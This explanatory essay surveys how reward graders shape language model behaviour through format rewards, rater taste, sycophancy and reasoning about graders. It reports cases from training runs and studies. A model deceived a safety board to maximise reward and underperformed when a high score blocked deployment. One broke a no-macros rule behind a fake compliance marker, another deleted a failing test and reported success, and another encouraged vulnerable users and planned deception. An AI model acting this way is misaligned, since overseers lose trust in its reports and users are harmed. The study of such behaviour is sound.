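A large format reward can also make a model avoid steps that would help it answer. He, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model, *FrameThinker*, to answer questions about long videos. The model started with a sparse sample of frames and could then request more from a particular stretch, look up the frame number for a given time, or answer. When the researchers added a format reward about as large as the reward for a correct answer, the model's requests for frames dropped rapidly early in training.

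Their explanation is that answering at once, even with a guess, was a safe way to collect the format reward. Each request gave the model another chance to make a format error and end up with nothing. Let *g* be the chance that an immediate guess is right, *v* the chance of being right after viewing more frames, *e* the chance of a format error along the way and *F* the format reward, with a correct answer worth one point. Viewing more frames pays if

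$$(1-e)(v+F) > g+F, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad (1-e)\,v-g > eF$$

The term *eF* is the format reward the model can expect to lose by making requests. Suppose that guesses are right 30 percent of the time, that three requests for frames raise this to 40 percent, and that each request has a 5 percent chance of an error. The model then makes all three without an error 86 percent of the time. With no format reward, viewing earns 0.34 on average and guessing earns 0.30. With a format reward of one point, viewing earns 1.20 and guessing earns 1.30. In this example, guessing earns more whenever the format reward exceeds about 0.3.

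A model would make fewer of these errors with practice, but it gets no practice if it stops making requests. A format reward can therefore lock in a bad strategy that more training would have corrected.

He and colleagues removed the format reward. An invalid request still ended the attempt without the point for a correct answer, so training still favored valid ones. They then tried adding a bonus for making requests. When the bonus didn't depend on the answer, the model sometimes repeated one simple request in a loop and its reasoning became repetitive. Giving the bonus only for correct answers solved that problem, but some requests still contradicted the reasoning before them, such as asking for different frames from those the model had just chosen. They added a rule-based check that gave such attempts zero. The resulting model scored 56.1 percent on Video-Holmes, a test of reasoning about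 videos, against 27.8 percent for the model it started from, though most of that improvement may have come from other parts of the method.

Ordinary training updates are enough to explain the drop in requests. Immediate answers scored higher on average than attempts with requests, so training made them more common. This could happen without the model representing the format reward or weighing the risk.

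### Correct answers that a checker rejects

Checkers can miss a correct answer because of its position or format. One of Lyu's questions is about a runner's average speed. The starting model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but a program that checks only boxed answers gave the starting model zero.

Such misses were common. Among multiple-choice responses with an answer that Lyu's program could read, only 26.6 percent of those from the starting models and 58.3 percent of those from the trained models contained a box. A program that reads only boxes would miss the answers in the rest. Lyu's more tolerant program also made mistakes. In about a tenth of responses, it found no answer but the language-model readers did.

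These rates are for evaluation, and they mostly concern answers in the wrong place. Notation causes further errors: Lyu cites a 2025 study of mathematical verifiers by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, which found that rule-based programs miss equivalent answers in other formats. The rules that Yang and colleagues describe would probably have this problem. Their prompt asks for fractions in LaTeX, and both `\frac{1}{2}` and `\dfrac{1}{2}` meet that requirement and print the same fraction, though the second prints it larger. If the key is `\frac{1}{2}`, an answer of `\dfrac{1}{2}` doesn't match it as text, and ordinary software for reading numbers can't interpret either as one half.

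A checker that makes such errors misjudges the substance of some answers, but on its own it may still never rank a wrong answer above a correct one. Adding a format reward can cause that. In Yang and colleagues' recipe, a correct answer in an unexpected notation earns only its format points, the same as a correctly formatted wrong answer. If a stray sentence also follows the tags, the correct answer scores below the wrong one.

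If all four sampled answers to a problem equal one half but the grader accepts only the one that matches the answer key's notation, GRPO reinforces that notation as strongly as it would a correct method. It also makes the other three solutions less likely, even though they are correct.

### What the prompt leaves to infer

A model can follow a format rule in its prompt without knowing who or what will check it. Reasoning about the grader adds little when the model already complies. On ordinary mathematics problems, 96 to 97 percent of the answers that Lyu's program could read were in a box, both before and after training. If a correct answer loses its full point for a missing box and the model is right half the time, perfect compliance would add at most 0.02 to the average score. Subtracting the earlier illustrative penalty of 0.01 for reasoning about the grader would leave a net gain of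 at most 0.01.

R1-Zero saw the same tags in every training prompt, so it could also have learned them as a habit. Consistent with this, training with one fixed format did not make it reliable with others. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that R1-Zero scored 46.6 percent on IF-Eval, which measures whether a model can produce text in a required format. R1, which had much broader training, scored 83.3 percent.

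Such habits can fail when the checker changes. One checker Lyu tested looks for a line beginning with "Answer:". It gave the trained models exactly 0 percent in most of the comparisons where it could be tested fairly, because they put their answers in boxes. The prompts never mentioned such a line, so reasoning about the checker would have helped only if the model had guessed the rule.

A model has more to work out when a parsing rule is unstated, and more of the score can depend on that rule than on most grader quirks. Suppose a model is right half the time, its usual notation matches 80 percent of answer keys, and thinking about the checker raises this to 90 percent. If a mismatch loses the whole point, the thinking adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the average score, or 0.04 after subtracting the same 0.01 for the extra thinking. The same improvement in satisfying a 0.1-point preference for headings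 would add only 0.01, leaving no net gain. But the gain from matching the notation depends on guessing it well, and the model has little basis for a guess if the keys come from several sources with different notations and the prompt gives no sign of which applies.

A model has better clues about what hidden tests contain. A coding problem may include one or two examples, while the grader runs many more cases. A model can use general programming knowledge to guess that these include empty lists, negative numbers or very large inputs. Routinely handling unusual inputs is enough for many of these cases, but it doesn't settle whether an empty list should return None or raise an error. That choice varies from problem to problem, so a model could gain by considering what the test writer probably expected.

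This may just be ordinary care about a specification. A programmer whose output feeds another program also has to check what that program accepts, and that isn't gaming a grader. An example from the data DeepSeek used to train R1 supports this view. The task is to write a small dictionary class. The chain of thought covers whether capital letters matter, the fact that an example prints its message without quotation marks, and what should happen if a word is empty. The problem doesn't specify what to do with an empty word, and the code is left as it is. The reasoning includes much of what a hidden test might check, without mentioning tests or a grader.

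The reply shows that thinking about a parser can be harmless and useful, but not that such thinking is never about the grader. If the model had considered in its chain of thought what the tests would do with an empty word, that would have been grader reasoning, even if it had led to the same code. As long as the specification and the tests agree, reasoning about either one earns the same reward, so training doesn't favor either.

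A model that tries to follow the specification and one that reasons about the grader will write different code when the specification and the tests conflict. Suppose the instructions say that an empty list should raise an error, but an example suggests that the hidden tests require None. The first model raises the error or points out the contradiction, while the second returns None. If the tests do require None, training rewards the second model. Developers can prevent this by checking their tests against the instructions. They can also spare models from guessing how answers will be parsed by stating the rule in the prompt or accepting every equivalent notation.

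## Rater taste in tone and presentation

A model can read a format rule in its prompt, but raters seldom say that they like a warm opening or a bulleted list. Tastes in tone also take more forms than a preference for length, and raters disagree about them more.

### Changing one feature at a time

Jargon, lists and flattery often appear together in long answers, so a correlation can't show which of them a grader likes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features separately: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, meaning many general statements in place of a few specific ones. They had GPT-4o answer a question, then rewrite the answer to add one feature and change nothing else. Because rewriting can change an answer in other ways too, they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewritten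 versions. They used 100 questions per feature, and those for flattery all expressed an opinion, for example on whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques.

Four reward models and three language-model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) compared the versions. Three people also judged each pair, and their majority choice counted as the human preference. The reward models chose the version with lists 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people did. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 20.9 percent for people, so they had not learned people's dislike of jargon. There was a similar gap for length. The reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time, while the language-model judges chose it in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs.

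Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs, partly because the human votes were noisy. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people voting at random would average 0.75. The raters scored 0.741 on flattery and 0.719 on length, so they hardly shared a taste on those features that a grader could match. Agreement on vagueness was higher, at 0.857, but the three raters for that feature were the researchers themselves.

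The training data partly explains the jargon result. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training set, when only one answer had jargon, raters chose it 54.4 percent of the time. For lists the figure was 65.5 percent. Experts may use more jargon and also write better answers, in which case the raters were rewarding the expertise. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to favor the jargon itself.

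To correct the reward models, the researchers added training pairs in which the losing answer had been rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. This cut the preference for jargon by 25.8 points and for vagueness by 29.8, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. Disagreement rose on lists, from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, and on flattery, from 40.6 to 44.4 percent. Both rises are within the margin of error, but one would expect them from correcting a preference that was no stronger than people's own.

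### Bold type, lists and emoji

An earlier study shows how much graders differ. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers that had a certain feature, removed it, and asked graders to choose between the two versions. A grader indifferent to the feature would choose each version half the time. These are the results for six of the seven graders, as the percentage of choices that went to the version with the feature:

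| Grader | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 85.0 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 28.5 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 30.5 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 21.0 |

Five of these six graders strongly favoured bold type, so a habit of using it would do well under almost any of them. Skywork-Critic nearly always chose the version with emoji, while FsfairX nearly always rejected it, so no fixed habit of using or avoiding emoji suits both.

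In the human votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, people favored bold, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, though less strongly than GPT-4 did. Unlike GPT-4, they did not favor emoji. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* also found that emoji had almost no effect on human votes, with a coefficient of −0.0048 for emoji count, compared with +0.0262 for a positive tone and −0.0463 for a neutral one.

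Graders may share a preference for bold partly because they represent text in similar ways. *SteerRM* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into simpler features, and found one feature that responds to the asterisks that mark bold type. Features like this carried over well from one reward model to another. However, a reward model can detect bold without rewarding it, and the models differed in how much they relied on these features.

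A reward model can learn to prefer bold type or lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on 71,600 comparisons, from which they had removed answers with bold type or lists. It chose bold 57.5 percent of the time. Adding about 500 pairs that marked the bold version as better, or 0.7 percent of the data, raised this to 88.0 percent. The same proportion of pairs favouring lists raised the preference for lists from 51.0 to 77.5 percent. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the experiment with both kinds of pair at once and got 89.0 percent for bold and 92.5 percent for lists. The added pairs are unusually effective because their two answers differ only in formatting, so the reward model can learn nothing else from them.

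Researchers still treat reward models' bias toward presentation as an open problem. In September 2026, *Patterning in Practice* and *BiasReducer* both tested reward models on RM-Bench, whose hard section checks whether a model scores a plain correct answer above a wrong one that is longer or has Markdown formatting.

### Agreement with the user

A preference for a warm tone becomes a preference about substance when the warmest answer is one that agrees with the user. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's human preference data on 23 features, such as whether one answer was more truthful or more empathetic, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the most predictive features,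 though no feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The data also favoured truthful answers.

They also tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. In 95 percent of cases, it scored an answer that convincingly agreed with the misconception higher than a brief correction. That figure reflects a preference for explanation as well as agreement, since the brief correction gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45 percent of the time. This was close to a worst case, because the researchers had chosen each agreeing answer as the one a similar reward model scored highest out of 4,096 samples.

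Training on such scores had a less clear effect. Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to slant its feedback towards the user's opinion and to repeat users' mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several answers from another model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often. Some sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning.

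More recent work suggests that one kind of sycophancy comes from post-training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training but appeared in every model after it. When the objection named an alternative answer, most post-trained models gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones. This looks like a reflex triggered by the objection, although a model trying to please the user would also give way regardless of its confidence.

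Sharma and colleagues found something closer to adapting to an audience. They asked five assistants for feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions. The feedback became more positive when a user added "I really like the poem" or claimed to have written the text, and more negative when the user said they disliked it. The user isn't the grader here, but a rater who reads the conversation also sees the user's remark and may judge the reply by how much it would please the user. An assistant could then earn reward just by habitually praising whatever users claim to have written.

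### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

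OpenAI's usual tests missed the problem. Scores on its evaluation datasets looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and it released the model. Late on Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to ChatGPT's model, to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback for responses that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

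The episode fits the idea that models learn the manner their graders prefer, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

In an experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would put a heart on a message. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3), alongside fixed rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7 percent at a weight of 0.1 and 28 percent at 0.3. The models' tone became more positive, with more exclamation marks, while average length changed by no more than 2 percent.

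The models also learned to say goodbye more often, and the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 and then 2.8 percent. Users tended to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data a message with "bye" was twice as likely as an average one to receive a heart. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot and the trained model replied that it had been nice chatting. At the higher weight, the model answered a user's gibberish with repeated farewells.

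The grader in training was the reward model, and it scored the farewell highly even though it was a reply to a greeting. Saying goodbye there looks like a crude habit, since nobody who had thought about the user would do it, but a model reasoning well about its actual grader could have written the same thing. So we can't tell from the farewells whether habit or reasoning produced them.

### The goblins

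After releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI heard complaints that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the release and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The company wasn't alarmed until GPT-5.4, when the words became even more common.

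A second investigation found that mentions of goblins were concentrated under Nerdy, one of several personalities ChatGPT users could then choose. Nerdy's system prompt described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who used playful language to undercut pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, making them about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere. The prompt's call for whimsy could account for some of this difference.

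OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited. This is weaker evidence that the reward favored the words themselves than changing one word and scoring the answer again would be. Answers with goblins may have been more playful throughout, and the reward may have favored that instead. Either way, training would have made the creature words more likely, because an answer's advantage applies to all its tokens.

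OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, which explained the goblins there but not elsewhere. During training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt as with it. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training to the rest of the model's behaviour.

It also described a loop that could carry the habit into later models:

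1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The model uses the word more often in the answers it samples during training.
4. OpenAI reuses some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers.
5. The model trained on them produces the word still more readily.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. In the same search, it identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

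OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI also instructed Codex not to mention creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request, as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

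### Why the habit spread

The model mentioned goblins even without the Nerdy prompt, as we would expect from a habit. A model that tracked which grader was present would have mentioned them only under that prompt. This would have been easy, since the prompt stated the condition explicitly.

OpenAI doesn't describe a mechanism for the equal relative rise, but a simple one would produce it. A language model gives each possible next token a raw score *z*, and the token's probability is proportional to e^*z*. If training raises the score for "goblin" by the same amount δ in every context, a small probability *p* changes as follows:

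$$p \;\to\; p\,e^{\delta}\ \text{(approximately)}$$

With δ at 1.1, the probability triples under every prompt. A word's 1 percent chance under the Nerdy prompt becomes about 3 percent, and a 0.01 percent chance under another prompt becomes about 0.03 percent. A rule tied to the Nerdy prompt would not have changed the second probability.

Another possible explanation is that the model learned to mention goblins in ordinary answers because answers written under the Nerdy prompt were reused as general fine-tuning examples. The habit would then have spread through the fine-tuning data rather than during reinforcement learning. Goblin mentions rose both with and without the prompt during training, which suggests that the reward spread the habit directly, but OpenAI doesn't specify whether that training included any reused answers. For GPT-5.5, the reused data seems the more likely explanation.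 OpenAI's remedy doesn't show which explanation is right because it both removed the reward and filtered the data. Training two copies of a model under the same reward, one with the reused answers and one without, could distinguish between them.

Even a direct leak wouldn't prove that the model had no beliefs about its grader, because it might have wrongly guessed that all its graders enjoyed goblins. Habit is the simpler explanation, since it doesn't require such a guess.

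This case may not generalise far. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any other reward penalised goblins, so the model lost little or no reward by using them outside Nerdy. If graders elsewhere had disliked creatures, the model would have had to learn to tell the conditions apart.

### Raters who want different things

Raters often disagree about tone. *GrowLoop* (2026), a study of how people rate conversational replies, found that raters were unanimous on only about half of the responses. They disagreed about length, tone, stock phrases, what the user was feeling, and whether to offer advice. One rater may find a brief reply cold while another finds it suitably restrained, and the study attributes these differences to culture, life experience and preferred ways of communicating. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), raters agreed more on which text had the better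 content than on which had the better style.

A grader's taste can also change with the kind of writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 language-model judges on subjective preferences in writing from different cultures. On average, the judges matched the human choice 53.9 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A typical judge's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11.4 points across genres. Meta's hearts also varied by use, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

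This makes guessing the rater's taste in tone more useful than guessing their taste in length. Suppose that 60 percent of raters like a warm tone, the rest dislike it, and satisfying a rater adds 0.1 to the score. Always writing warmly satisfies 60 percent. If the model can identify the rater's taste from the conversation four times out of five, reasoning about it satisfies 80 percent and raises the average score by 0.02, or by 0.01 after subtracting the illustrative penalty of 0.01 used earlier.

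The gain disappears when the model has no information about the rater, which is usually the case with paid raters. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model generally knows nothing about the person who will rate it, so it can learn only what works on average across all raters. The paper notes an exception for raters who hold the conversation themselves and reveal some of their tastes in it. Ordinary users who press a thumbs-up button can also reveal their tastes this way. A chatbot with memory may know even more about them, and OpenAI reported that memory had made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

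Clues help only if the model can interpret them, and more reasoning doesn't guarantee that it can. In *Beyond Correctness*, judges that reasoned before choosing were no better overall at predicting people's taste in writing. OpenAI's o3, set to reason at length, matched the human choice 48.1 percent of the time, against 57.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But those judges had to predict a general human preference, which may be harder than inferring the taste of someone who has repeatedly complained about small talk in the conversation.

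Williams and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence that training can fit a model's manner to the person rating it. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users who wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. Most of the simulated users rated honest advice well, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Each conversation began with background on the user, which implied that those in the minority were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were in this minority, the model learned to encourage them while still giving the others appropriate advice. It also learned to treat the two groups differently when the background didn't describe the minority as gullible.

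The minority's ratings were wrong on substance, so this goes well beyond a quirk of tone. But unlike in the goblin case, encouraging the wrong user lowered the model's score, and training produced behaviour that changed with the rater. In a related experiment on political questions, the model inferred users' opinions from how they phrased a question and learned to agree with them strongly.

Neither result shows that the model reasoned about ratings. It wrote no chain of thought during training, and a habit of encouraging users with certain traits would have earned the same reward. Williams and colleagues later took a version of the model trained with 10 percent of users in the minority and gave it a private space to reason in. When it encouraged someone to do harm, it almost always justified this by appealing to that person's well-being, and sometimes it planned to deceive them for their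 own good. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who justify what they already want to do. They caution that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it can't rule out that the model represented what each user would reward.

*APM* (2026) proposes a fairer test, which would reward a model only for working out a particular person's taste. Each simulated user has attributes and an unstated style preference, and the test links the two at random. Gardeners might prefer formal replies in one draw and casual ones in another. A model that is always polite and thorough gains as much in some draws as it loses in others, so its expected score is zero even if the judge likes polite, thorough answers. Stereotypes about gardeners don't help either. To score above zero, the model has to infer the preference from its earlier conversations with the user.

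## Grader reasoning observed while recent models were trained

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published measurements showing that reasoning about graders became more common as their own large models were trained. OpenAI looked for this reasoning in what the model wrote, while Anthropic also searched the model's activations. Williams and colleagues could read their model's private reasoning only after training had ended, and most research on length, format and tone didn't look at reasoning at all.

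### What o3 wrote about being scored

Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied a period of o3's reinforcement learning that was meant to improve capabilities and came before any safety training. They tested checkpoints from that period and used an automated monitor to detect metagaming in the chains of thought. Metagaming is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's narrative. Such reasoning counts as metagaming even if the model believes the user is real.

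Metagaming rose on hard engineering tasks and on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by not falsifying a log under pressure. OpenAI had not trained o3 on the alignment tests, so something in its training on other tasks strengthened this reasoning. A narrower measure, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent on the alignment tests and stayed at zero on the engineering tasks. Later copies of the model were not significantly better at telling real conversations from tests when asked, so training had probably made the model more likely to mention that it might be in a test rather than better at recognising one.

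Reasoning about reward also became more explicit. In one test, the model fills in a survey privately and must then give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking. In one chain of thought, o3 considered what to tell the board "to maximize final reward". In some cases the model searched its environment for a grader it assumed was there. Early in training, it rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and they more often referred to something outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms, which a simple search for "grader" would have missed.

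In the log-falsification test, the share of o3's samples with metagaming rose steadily while the number of reasoning tokens stayed roughly constant. At least in that test, then, the increase wasn't a side effect of longer reasoning scoring better and leaving more room for every subject. It could still have been a side effect of some other useful kind of reasoning that takes no more words.

The reasoning also depended on what was at stake. In one version of a question-answering test, o3 was told that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a second version, a score below the threshold would block it. Reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to do badly on purpose. A verbal tic, such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, would probably have increased in both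 versions.

### More grader reasoning, little reward hacking

Over the same stretch of training, the rate of successful reward hacking that OpenAI observed across all its training environments remained very low. This suggests that grader reasoning did not increase mainly because it helped models cheat. A model that thinks about hidden tests might find ways to pass them without solving the problem, and the extra reward would strengthen the thinking, but if this had been the main cause, OpenAI should have seen many successful hacks.

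Several other explanations fit the low rate. Thinking about hidden tests can earn reward honestly by leading a model to write more careful code. The reasoning might also have helped o3 satisfy small preferences for layout or tone, which nobody would record as a hack. Some hacks may also have gone unnoticed. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't test these explanations against one another or connect metagaming to a particular grader preference. Their results show that reasoning about the grader can grow with little visible exploitation, but not that grader quirks caused the growth.

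They think metagaming is useful enough that heavy reinforcement learning might favour it in any sufficiently capable model. More recent training runs at OpenAI showed the same increase. Metagaming had no simple relation to bad behaviour. In the survey test, o3's reasoning covered a growing range of things that might earn reward, but the model misbehaved about as often at the end of this training as at the start.

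OpenAI then gave o3 alignment training, after which metagaming fell sharply in one test and more than doubled in another:

| Test | Metagaming after capability training | Metagaming in the released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A coding task that is impossible to complete | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions on which a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Misaligned actions in the log test also fell, from 95.2 to 0.7 percent of samples. The model may have learned to behave well for the intended reasons or just not to write down its metagaming. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish between these explanations.

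Written metagaming is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of the company's internal Codex conversations and in about 0.03 percent of model turns in a ChatGPT sample. The two samples came from different models, so the rates aren't comparable.

### Claude and the unnamed grader

Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the model's testing and safety, reproduces chains of thought from early in training in which the model wrote about a grader that nobody had mentioned. In most of these sessions, the model was operating a computer through its screen. Some details, such as having only one usable application, hinted that the computer didn't belong to an ordinary user, but nothing clearly indicated training or grading.

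In one session, the model was scheduling a social media post for a business. The user wanted no hashtags in the body because the hashtag belonged in the signature. The model considered adding the signature by hand in case the grader checked for it. It then reread the instruction and listed what the grader probably checked, including that the body had a promotional code and no hashtags. Its reasoning about the grader mostly led it to recheck what the user had said.

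In another session, the model was building a query in a web analytics tool and could identify a goal by its name or its number. It concluded that either would work and chose the name as "perhaps more defensible/readable", so it was choosing based on presentation, with the grader in mind. The transcript doesn't show whether the choice affected the grade.

A third user asked for a lesson to go live automatically on a date that had already passed according to the computer's clock. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be set to an earlier date and considered how to satisfy the grader in that case, but it didn't ask the user about the date.

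Anthropic found these cases concerning because they imply that the model at that stage prioritized appearing to succeed over succeeding. It saw no clear examples of such open reasoning about graders in the final model, which also made fewer misleading claims of success than its predecessors. But the final model might still have been reasoning about graders without writing it down, which a monitor that reads only the chain of thought couldn't detect.

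### Turning activations into text

To look for unwritten reasoning, Anthropic used a tool called a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May. An autoencoder consists of two networks, one that compresses its input and one that rebuilds the input from the compressed version. Here the input is an activation and the compressed version is a short piece of English:

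$$h \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{verbalizer}\ }\; \text{description} \;\xrightarrow{\ \text{reconstructor}\ }\; \hat h$$

1. A language model called the activation verbalizer receives the activation *h* from one token and writes a description.
2. A second model, the activation reconstructor, receives only the description and produces a new list of numbers, *ĥ*.
3. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*.

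The reconstructor can recover an activation from a description only if the description contains information about that activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found in their own quantitative tests that the descriptions become more informative over training.

However, the training score measures how well the numbers match, not whether the description is true. Training could therefore produce a private code between the two models, in which a false sentence reliably stands for a particular activation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post from a research training programme, tests this possibility. The researchers started one autoencoder from deliberately bad guesses, such as saying that a baking recipe was about dogs. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an autoencoder started from plausible guesses, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.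 The other autoencoder's share of plausible statements also fell during training, from 21 to 7.6 percent. According to the post, these results cast doubt on the method's usefulness if they hold at larger scale. They don't give an error rate for the autoencoders that Anthropic uses on Claude.

Even an accurate description is limited evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 warns that a description mentioning a concept indicates only that the model associates its situation with that concept, and doesn't establish that the model is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. A description containing the word "grader" is therefore weaker evidence than a sentence about graders in the chain of thought, which the model at least wrote itself.

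### Signs of a grader in the activations

In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview had already described two cases found with this method. In one, the model was instructed to complete a task without macros or scripts. It used macros anyway and put a variable that had no effect, No_macro_used, set to True, at the top of its script. The verbalizer described this variable as a "compliance marker" and a possible attempt to evade detection, though the model had written nothing about a grader.

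In the other case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. Descriptions of roughly 10 percent of the tokens mentioned a grader. The model had been told in its prompt that most of the reward came from passing the tests, so it is unsurprising that it represented a grader. Both cases involve breaking an instruction, which is a failure of substance. Anthropic did not test whether the unwritten reasoning affected what the model did.

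Anthropic tried to estimate how common awareness of grading was during Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning. It sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across the training, picked 50 random tokens from the model's turns in each, and had the verbalizer describe the activations at those tokens. A Claude-based classifier then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader or a rubric. In about 5 percent of episodes, the classifier found awareness that the model never wrote down and that wasn't a response to any mention of grading in the prompt.

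A second classifier flagged 0.5 percent of episodes for what Anthropic calls exploitative awareness, in which the model adapts its behaviour to game the grader instead of meeting the intended objective. That figure includes episodes whose prompts mentioned grading, many of which Anthropic considers fairly benign, so the flagged episodes aren't all part of the 5 percent.

The 5 percent figure could be too low or too high. If a fraction *p* of an episode's tokens show awareness, the chance that a random sample of 50 includes at least one of them is about

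$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

When *p* is 10 percent, as in the case of the deleted test, the sample almost always catches the awareness. When *p* is 0.1 percent, it catches only 4.9 percent of such episodes, which is why Anthropic thinks the true rate may be higher. But the same formula applies to false alarms. If the verbalizer and classifier together wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, and one flagged token were enough to flag an episode, they would flag 4.9 percent of episodes in which the model had no such awareness.

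Anthropic has some confidence from earlier experiments that the awareness was real, but it doesn't trust the method to give precise rates. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, also notes that the card's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Where awareness appeared in the training of Mythos 5

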